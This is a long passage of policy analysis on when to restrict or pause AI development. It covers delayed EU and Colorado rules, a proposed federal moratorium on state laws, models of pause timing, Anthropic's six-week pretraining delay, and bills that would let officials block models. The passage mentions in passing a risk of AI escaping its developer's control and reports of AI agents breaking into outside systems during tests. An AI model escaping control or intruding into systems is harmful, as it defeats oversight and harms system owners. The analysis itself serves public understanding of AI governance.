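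A fixed date avoids some of these difficulties because everyone can tell when it has arrived. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

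Outsiders will easily see whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor can stop anything. Hiring an auditor does not itself restrict any model. The companies will likely keep their promises, because they probably chose ones that were easy to keep.

### Start dates that move

EU lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems even though these were already law and didn't depend on a later decision to adopt them. The "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, delayed the requirements by 16 months for stand-alone systems, until December 2027, and by 12 months for systems built into products.

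Europe delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late. A company that sells software for screening job applicants needs to know how accurate it must be and what records to keep. Without standards, it might spend heavily on the wrong measures, so there was a reasonable case for delay. But the standards only cover how to comply, and Europe can learn little about whether the duties do more good than harm until they take effect.

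It is still unclear whether the extra time will be well used, because the new deadline for stand-alone systems is a year away. Since the final law dropped the Commission's proposed trigger, the duties are due to start even if the standards are late again. That makes the new deadline firmer on paper, but the old one was also fixed, and lawmakers still postponed it.

Moving a deadline also changes how companies treat the next one. Suppose preparing early costs a firm 10. Waiting costs 14 if the deadline holds and the firm has to rush, but only 6 if lawmakers postpone it, because clearer standards will make compliance cheaper. The firm should wait if it thinks a postponement is more likely than not. If many firms reason this way, most of them will be unprepared when the deadline approaches, and lawmakers will have a good reason to postpone it. The EU changed its date at the last minute, which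 rewarded the firms that had waited.

Colorado's AI Act had similar trouble. The law covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and requires developers and users of these systems to look for potential harms in advance. According to a Cato Institute paper, Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite worrying that it would deter an important industry. Dozens of small businesses and startups shared that concern. The law was to take effect in February 2026, which gave legislators more than a year and a half to improve it.

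Colorado's legislators couldn't agree on how to amend the state's AI act, so at a special session in August 2025 they moved its start to 30 June 2026. Two years after Governor Jared Polis signed the act, it had still not applied to anybody. One of the main disputes was how to divide responsibility between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. More time could help the two sides bargain, but it would not produce evidence about how the law worked.

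Utah offers a better example of delay with a purpose. Its 2024 law clarified how existing rules apply to AI, told officials to study how people in the state were using it, and let companies apply for temporary relief from particular regulations. The Cato Institute favours this kind of relief because officials can find gaps in the law while companies experiment. Small trials will still miss some harms, but Utah has at least made officials responsible for learning from the delay.

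### Stopping the states from deciding

In 2025 Congress considered barring states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The proposal was part of a large budget bill and went through several versions before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Supporters wanted a learning period like the one Thierer proposes, to give Congress time to work out a national policy. They had good reason to worry about the number of state bills. The Cato Institute, which urges states to show restraint, reports that legislators introduced more than 600 bills on AI in 2024. A startup can't easily follow 50 sets of rules, and a large state can in effect set the rules for smaller ones, because companies design their products for the biggest market. State governments may also lack the technical staff to enforce what they pass. The greatest loss may be the products that companies never built, which nobody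 can point to.

Fewer than 100 of those 600 bills became law, however, and many of those laws had little to do with how companies build AI. By May 2024, 28 states had passed laws to study AI, and 18 had made it a crime to create pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent. Colorado and Utah were the first to regulate AI models more generally.

Winter and Bullock want to avoid strict AI rules for now, but they opposed the moratorium because it would have removed options. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably not have repealed the moratorium if it proved a mistake, or replaced the state laws with a federal one. They also point out that Congress had never before displaced nearly all state regulation of a new technology without first deciding how to regulate it nationally.

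A rough calculation shows how much the moratorium might have reduced the chance of legislators acting on a serious harm. Suppose that, when evidence of the harm arrives, the states that matter most have a 40 percent chance of acting and Congress has a 10 percent chance. If these chances are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one of them acts. With the states barred, that falls to 10 percent, and Congress's chance of acting would have to more than quadruple to make up the difference. Supporters could reply that Congress would take more responsibility if it were the only legislature able to act, but the moratorium would remove one of the industry's main reasons to want a federal law, which is to escape the state ones.

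Winter and Bullock, like Salib, would rather Congress wait to see which state laws are harmful and then displace those. This advice has the same weakness as other arguments for waiting, because Congress passes so few laws that it may never displace the harmful ones. Winter and Bullock concede that this gradual approach will be hard to carry out, but answer that Congress usually displaces state laws as part of a bill that sets a federal rule, so it could replace state transparency requirements with federal ones in a single vote.

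The federal government has kept trying to block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. In 2026 Trahan and Obernolte drafted a narrower measure, a three-year bar on state AI development laws. By early December the mood in Congress had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a Transformer article, describes three major proposals, including one from Trahan, to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

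## Whether to pause AI development now or save the pause

A pause is a temporary halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI. It may be possible only once, or only for a few months, because competitors catch up, investors object, and voters who have seen one pause achieve nothing may not support another. If so, governments and companies must choose whether to pause now or later.

Option value can support either pausing now or saving the pause for later. Advanced AI may change the world irreversibly, so extra time to learn beforehand could be very valuable, and a company that stops training today can start again next year. But pausing now, while systems are weaker, may rule out a later pause, when researchers could learn more from it.

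Suppose a six-month pause would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points today, but by 8 points once AI can do most AI research, because researchers could then study the dangerous systems directly. A government that can pause only once should wait if its chance of managing to pause later is above 25 percent. If it can pause twice, it should also pause now, unless doing so lowers the chance of a second pause by more than 25 percentage points. An early pause might lower that chance by looking pointless, or raise it by giving officials practice.

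### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. He compares this to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Waiting isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and very advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths.

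Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if the launch succeeded. On those figures, launching gives them a longer expected life than never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 percent. But they may do better still by waiting for safety research to reduce that risk. In the simplest model, leaving out a very small term, they should wait as long as

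r × P > m × (1 − P)

where P is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, and m is the ordinary death rate of 2.5 percent a year. The left side is the risk removed by waiting. The right side is the share of people who die in the meantime and whom a launch would have saved.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and research removes 5 percent of what remains each year, the risk falls by only about 1 percentage point in the first year while 2 percent of people die waiting, so it is best to launch at once. If research removes 30 percent a year, it is best to wait about 3.2 years. At 90 percent a year, it is best to wait only 1.3 years, because the risk soon becomes small.

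Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary:

- Before AGI, progress is moderate, because researchers can study only weaker systems.
- For the first weeks or months after AGI, progress is very fast, because they can test the real system and use it to help them.
- For about another year, progress is still fast.
- For several years after that, it returns to roughly the earlier rate, and then it becomes very slow.

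Under this schedule, the best pause often starts when AGI becomes available and lasts a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, even speeding up development is worthwhile, to reach the productive period sooner.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, which nobody has measured. It also counts only people already alive. Bostrom acknowledges earlier work showing that very long delays could be justified if future generations count too. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it could be part of a better one.

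In another version of the model, the decision-maker runs safety tests during the pause and launches sooner if the system passes. A system with a 20 percent risk fails each test only 20 percent of the time, so the tests mostly identify very dangerous systems. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, and the pressure to ignore a bad result may be greatest when AGI is ready to sell.

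### When an earlier pause protects more

The economist Li Gan reaches a different conclusion about timing in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper models an 18-month period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as judgments rather than estimates. In the model, developing AI at full speed through this period carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of it.

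A company initially uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Its computing power doubles every six months. Running a powerful model is dangerous, and so is each step to a stronger one. A pause stops the steps, but the current model remains dangerous. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger for every later model, and a month of it at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of the danger still to come.

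The value of another month of pause is therefore the future danger it removes minus the danger of keeping the current model in operation. At the start this is

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

Here 1.386 is the total danger ahead. A total of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.386 means 75 percent. The value of a month turns negative just before month 16, because the current model is very dangerous by then and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce.

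Gan compares 12-month pauses that begin at different times, in which an AI company moves computing power from capability research to safety research. A later start could be better because stronger models might make safety research more productive and knowledge from weaker models might become outdated.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk of catastrophe with the best start |
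|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Starting the pause much later is best only when both changes occur together. Even then, waiting until month 9.2 reduces the risk to 27 percent instead of 30, a small gain given that the company might lose the ability to pause. With that possibility, waiting is better only if the company has at least about a 94 percent chance of keeping the ability.

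This result is better evidence against waiting until the last few months before superhuman AI, when three-quarters of the danger arrives, than for pausing now. It doesn't show that anyone should pause today, because month 0 in Gan's model is when AI fully automates software engineering, and a pause at month 0 could still come later than one begun now.

#### What a regulator can promise

The paper's main result concerns a regulator who wants to promise two things before knowing how productive safety research will be. The first is that the risk of catastrophe won't exceed about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The second is that no advance in capability will come more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

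Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving if all computing power went to safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet the ceiling within the permitted delay.

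Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. The company spends 12 months on safety alone, then develops AI at the original pace, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If research is 0.69 times as productive, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

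The paper doesn't settle whether any policy works for values between 0.57 and 0.69. A regulator who can't rule out that safety research is very unproductive can't honestly promise both safety and a short delay, so measuring what that research achieves is valuable even before a pause.

### Why rivals may refuse to wait

Gan represents the rival only as a deadline. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models the race itself, in which either of two states can launch AGI first. Launching costs I and succeeds with probability π. Success creates a prize V, and the state that comes second gets a share S of it. If the launch fails, both states lose D, whichever of them launched.

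Each state prefers launching first to letting its rival do so when

π × (1 − 2S) × V > I

The damage D does not appear, because a state suffers it equally if its rival's launch fails. But launching is worthwhile in itself only when

π × (1 − S) × V > I + (1 − π) × D

Tan's "suicide region" is where the race condition holds but the launch has a negative expected value. Suppose a launch costs 1 and has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, the state that launched gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If it fails, both lose 20. Launching first is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, while letting the rival launch is worth −10. Waiting loses its value because the rival would launch, so both states race, although both would be better off if neither launched.

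Tan considers three ways to restore it:

- Share the prize. In the example, neither state would rush if second place were worth more than 40 percent of it.
- Make whoever launches pay extra for failure. A penalty above 8 would stop this launch. Stopping every launch with a negative expected value, however large the prize, would take a penalty of 20, as much as the damage to one state. Somebody would have to collect the money in advance, since no court may be working after a global catastrophe.
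- Let each state verify the other's progress. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can afford to wait, but a state that learns it is about to lose may launch too early.

Tan also argues that a smaller disaster would not by itself stop the race, because a larger D doesn't change the race condition. A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival may even speed up to prevent a worse launch by the rival.

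This pessimism depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will launch. In the example, if the rival would launch only with probability x and otherwise nobody would, waiting is worth −10x, which is better than launching as long as x is below 60 percent. If the damage doubles to 40, the threshold rises to 80 percent. A frightening incident could therefore help after all, as could an agreement that each side only partly trusts.

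One problem with saving the pause until AGI is ready, as Bostrom favours, is that it would have to hold when launching is most tempting. In the model, with the same costs and odds, neither state would race for a prize below 2, so weak systems create little pressure to race.

### Work that moves abroad and stored computing power

A pause in one country may move the work to another, possibly to less careful developers. How long a country can safely pause therefore depends on its lead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

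Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which a leading company uses up its own lead. It needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it may continue after it is no longer needed or push development into military programmes. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but some countries might cheat, and a well-enforced ban might become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

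The other objection is that computing power and better algorithms accumulate during a pause, so AI advances rapidly when the pause ends. In Gan's model, however, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This is because the company resumes with more computing power and spends less time operating each of the dangerous intermediate models. But this result assumes that a step to a stronger model is no riskier when the company takes it faster. If moving faster adds risk, the accumulated computing power could make the pause harmful.

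Limiting the pace of development after the pause as well would be more reliable. Gan's policy does this by allowing only an eighth of computing power to be used for capability research. Someone would have to enforce that limit while companies had unused chips and impatient customers.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced a small voluntary pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic Delays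 Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low.

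Six weeks is the delay to one training run, while two to three days is the estimated delay to abilities that depend on all the research done before they appear. That research continues. Anthropic's staff can still use existing models, run smaller experiments and find better methods, so the January run will probably start from a better design than the November one would have. If the delayed model would have made research 6 percent faster, doing without it for an extra 42 days would lose about 2.5 days of progress.

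A wait that applies to every new model has a much larger effect. Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates. Those for repeated waits assume that the rule stays in force as AI takes over AI research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
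|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Even the 126-day delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

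The estimate of two to three days doesn't make Anthropic's delay worthless. Stolen weights can't be recovered, so six weeks of security work before the model exists could prevent a permanent loss even if other dangers arrive almost on schedule. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set the company back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished another pretraining run and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

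In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants to slow development instead. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

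Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He expects safety to require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he cares more about getting an agreement than about saving a pause of a few months for the perfect moment. Amodei appears to think a much shorter slowdown could be enough, in which case the timing of those few months matters a great deal.

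Anthropic's delay is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Tan's model, since the company chose to wait despite being in a close race. But giving up six weeks is much easier than giving up a year, and the next model is not yet the kind of prize Tan has in mind.

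## Ways to keep a later restriction possible

In the worked model, a government that isn't ready to restrict AI can still prepare for a later restriction in three ways. It can raise *q*, the chance of acting later. It can find out sooner how dangerous the technology is. Or it can reduce the loss from a mistaken restriction, by raising the recoverable share φ or making repeal more likely.

Faster learning strengthens the case for waiting. With Pindyck's original figures, getting an answer in three years instead of ten lowers the break-even *q* from 0.85 to 0.64. Making mistakes less damaging, however, strengthens the case for acting now.

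| What changes | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Faster learning | Incident reports, audits, government tests, protection for whistleblowers | Somebody still has to act on the findings |
| Higher *q* | Security for model weights, the ability to shut systems down, expert staff, a legal power to block a model | They can't recall published copies |
| Cheaper mistakes | Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews, narrow bans | A restriction that proves necessary may lapse |

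Members of Congress have proposed measures of the first two kinds. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing centre, to track how far AI systems can develop other AI systems by themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down and to preserve records when something goes wrong.

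### Winter and Bullock's programme

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock combine many such measures into one programme. They want governments to avoid strict AI rules for now but quickly build the ability to write and enforce good ones. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI may change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how society should manage them.
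3. A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption separates them from Rinehart, whose regulators can simply hold their authority in reserve. The main measures are these:

- **Reporting.** Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to the government. Under an abandoned Biden-era proposal, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Auditors would later check whether companies follow their own policies.
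- **Whistleblower protection.** California's law on advanced AI protects only certain employees whose work concerns catastrophic risks. A federal bill would protect people who report a serious danger to the government even if nobody has broken a law.
- **Evaluations.** Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart gets about ten times as much.
- **Security of model weights.** The government would write detailed standards and could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts.
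- **Hiring.** Agencies would recruit more experts than they need today, perhaps with a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency.

They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

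Winter and Bullock's programme is "radical" in how much they would spend on it. They think the stakes justify funding a measure even if it has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. They do want to avoid losing innovation, and they say their measures would put only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI, where both work, made the weaker claim in its announcement that such policies impose no "significant costs on innovation".

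The paperwork probably does cost little, but the programme is supposed to make a later restriction credible, and the prospect of a restriction discourages investment before the government adopts one. A company that expected the government to stop a dangerous system would build less, or build something else. This effect would not be negligible, but it would often be good, because a late restriction does less damage when people have invested less. If the programme didn't affect investment at all, the most likely reason would be that companies didn't expect anyone to use the new capacity.

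### The objections they answer

Some critics fear that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that the powers to gather information and hire experts are not easily abused. They think it is short-sighted to keep regulators weak on purpose, because an unprepared government may regulate harshly and badly in a crisis.

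Flexible rules can also let an agency bypass voters. An agency that can quickly rewrite a definition doesn't need a vote in Congress and may skip public comment. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off, but they think an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as suddenly taking over AI development in a secret military project.

They take deliberate abuse of power more seriously, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example. So they leave broader emergency powers out of their programme, although they admit that a real emergency might call for them. They would also bar officials from using AI systems that readily carry out illegal orders.

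Others would leave most of the work to private regulators, which can hire and adapt faster than government. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but point out that the leading proposals still need a competent government office to license those regulators. A group of companies also can't force a reckless competitor to follow its standards.

Readers raised two further problems in comments on a shorter version by Bullock (2026). One wrote that deciding when to use the option is harder than building it. Winter and Bullock say only that governments should act when regulation clearly becomes necessary, which is much vaguer than a trigger. The other reader pointed to a Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, after which the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Experts may be reluctant to join an agency whose priorities can change suddenly, and its findings will be easier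 to dismiss as political.

### Capacity without the will to use it

Winter and Bullock say less about whether politicians will still want to act. They write that a strong response could become "politically inevitable" once AI is clearly causing dire risks. But they concede that Congress passes few laws, and that nobody thought a bill for compulsory federal evaluations had a serious chance of passing.

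In the earlier example, a legislature had a 0.8 chance of keeping its power to restrict AI and a 0.6 chance of using it, so *q* was 0.48. If the programme raises the chance of keeping the power to 0.95, *q* rises only to 0.57. Waiting broke even at a *q* of 0.85, which would still require the chance of using the power to be almost 0.9. If investment and lobbying lower that chance to 0.45 while the agencies are hiring, *q* falls to 0.43, below the original 0.48.

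Better information can help with this, but mainly when the danger is large. In the example based on Coate and Morris's model, the restriction failed because the company would pay more than the politician wanted for blocking it. A well-staffed agency doesn't change either amount by itself, but if its tests showed that the harm was more than 24 a year instead of 15, the politician would want more than the company could offer, and the restriction would pass. Winter and Bullock's confidence is therefore more reasonable for catastrophic risks than for moderate harms, if the evidence is clear enough to convince a politician who would rather not see it.

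Events in 2026 give some idea of how hard that is. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction drew wide attention, and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into more outside systems during tests. Republican senators still blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House and the companies agreed on voluntary measures instead. The November elections may have changed the odds of passing legislation, but CAISI played no part in any such change.

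### Three bills that would let officials block a model

Congress may lack the will to pass a restriction later, so it could vote early to give an official the power to block dangerous models. The official could then act when the evidence arrives, without a new law. Companies that wanted to remove the power would have to get a law passed themselves, which would be hard because Congress is slow.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals of this kind. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

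| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organisations | By blocking it, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organisations | By withholding the approval that every release would need |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | By enforcing safety standards or ordering a halt |

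The bills differ in what happens if officials are too busy or too timid to decide. Under MONITOR, a model without approval stays off the market, so an understaffed regulator would hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. Under FRONTIER, a release can go ahead unless somebody stops it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the risk of that default in another framework, which lets developers release a model if CAISI misses its testing deadline. Such a requirement works only if the agency has enough staff to test on time, which is a good argument for Winter and Bullock's hiring plans.

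The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest in development. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Such limits can work before anyone publishes the weights or builds a business on the model.

The act would also be slow to take effect. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would not apply until December 2028. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but until then would lack the full system of standards and tests needed to judge which models to stop. Winter and Bullock propose roughly the opposite order, with information first and no new emergency powers.

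Some of the wait is hard to avoid, because the government has to recruit evaluators before it can place them in companies. Reporting duties need much less preparation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would have started a compulsory testing programme within 90 days. MONITOR and FRONTIER don't need a large government testing staff, but they can't work fully until there are enough competent independent organisations.

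A legal power also needs an office to use it. The July version of FRONTIER allowed emergency orders, subject to a hearing and court review, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that this version also cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents to 72 hours, from 15 days in an earlier draft. But another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, found that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the office's head without Senate confirmation. The chance of acting later would then depend heavily on the Secretary's choice.

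That arrangement makes both neglect and abuse more likely. The government already reviews new models before release under a nominally voluntary framework, and in August five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). A law with published standards and a right to appeal could restrain officials as well as empower them.

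#### How high to set the bar

Companies also have views on how strong the power should be. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

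Anthropic called these "sensible policies" that it had openly advocated since June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release and forestall stronger laws.

A high bar protects companies from officials who want to punish them, a danger Anthropic knows well. But Anthropic's experience also suggests the bar may be too high. After it strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, its evidence of danger stayed inconclusive for months. A regulator in the same position would struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent. Congress could therefore pass this draft believing it had kept its options open, then find that officials could almost never use them.

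The three stronger proposals have little time left in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors published their outline to invite comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

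### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause, which gives a rule an expiry date, should reassure people who fear that an early restriction will remain in force after the reasons for it are gone. But it helps only if lawmakers let bad rules expire and renew good ones.

Pindyck's figures show that a sunset clause helps only if the legislature is likely enough to renew the policy when damage proves high. Suppose the government adopts the policy now, φ is 0.9, and a sunset clause always ends the policy after ten years if damage proves low. This is worth $0.18 billion more today than a policy that is never repealed. But if damage proves high and a deadlocked legislature fails to renew the policy and never revives it, society then suffers $3.75 billion of damage and saves only $1.8 billion in costs. Overall, the sunset clause is better than the permanent policy only if the chance of such a failure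 is below about 28 percent.

American experience includes several kinds of outcome:

- In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. It did not renew the ban, which ended in 2004.
- In 2001 the Patriot Act gave investigators new surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions had an end date. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.
- In July 2023 a federal programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists lapsed. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and much of the industry supported it, but the Senate did not act in time.

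So rules with sunset clauses sometimes lapse, but the chemical programme shows that a rule can lapse without anyone having judged it a failure. Because these are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, we can't infer from them how often each outcome occurs.

#### The spaceflight learning period

A sunset clause can also apply to a period without rules. The 2004 spaceflight law barred passenger safety rules until December 2012. Congress moved that date to 2015, then to 2023 and, after several short extensions, to January 2028, which lengthens the wait from eight years to 23.

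There was a good reason for the early extensions. Commercial American spacecraft carried no paying passengers until 2021, so in 2012 regulators had learned little about how to protect them. That reason has weakened as flights have accumulated. In October 2014 a spacecraft broke up on a test flight, killing one of its pilots, yet about a year later Congress extended the bar by eight years.

Congress made the mistake of measuring a learning period in years. If the period had ended after a certain number of passenger flights, it would have lasted until there was something to learn from, and nobody could have used a shortage of flights to justify another extension. Lawmakers could still have changed the number.

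The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposes a three-year national learning period for AI. It also contains transparency rules for advanced systems, so the public should learn something while states wait. But it too measures the period in years, and the companies that benefit would have strong reason to ask for more time.

#### What should expire

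The draft bill that Trahan and Obernolte circulated in June 2026 contained a sunset clause that, according to the Cato Institute, would have ended all of its provisions on CAISI after three years. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explained that the centre could pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. But an expert with a good job in industry might hesitate to join an office that could close in 2029. If Congress wants to keep a later restriction possible, it makes more sense to put an end date on the restriction than on the office that would advise Congress whether to renew it.

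### Scheduled reviews and narrow bans

Under a scheduled review, a rule stays in force if lawmakers do nothing, but officials must reassess it by a set date. This keeps the rule from expiring by accident. It also makes a bad rule easier to keep, since lawmakers can ignore the review's report.

Reviews are more useful when the reviewers can change the rule themselves, as the NIH director could after Asilomar. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes something similar for AI (ARI, 2026). The government would set binding safety standards on a fixed cycle, and courts would promptly review any emergency order. A fixed cycle makes tightening a standard as routine as loosening it. Companies would also know when the next change may come, so investors should worry less than they would about a rule that could change at any moment.

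Lawmakers can also limit the harm from a mistake by banning only one use. The EU's ban on software that removes clothes from photographs has little effect on companies that sell ordinary image editors. If lawmakers later found a legitimate use for the software, companies could quickly offer it again, so φ is high. Officials also get practice finding violators and defending their decisions in court, which could make a broader restriction easier to enforce.

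But politicians can treat a narrow ban as proof that they have dealt with AI, much as the rules on napalm may have delayed action on cluster munitions. Banning a use also leaves the model as capable as before. That is acceptable when the harm comes from what customers do with a product. But if the danger is that a model could escape its developer's control, banning uses does little to help, because the company would have to stop before building the model.
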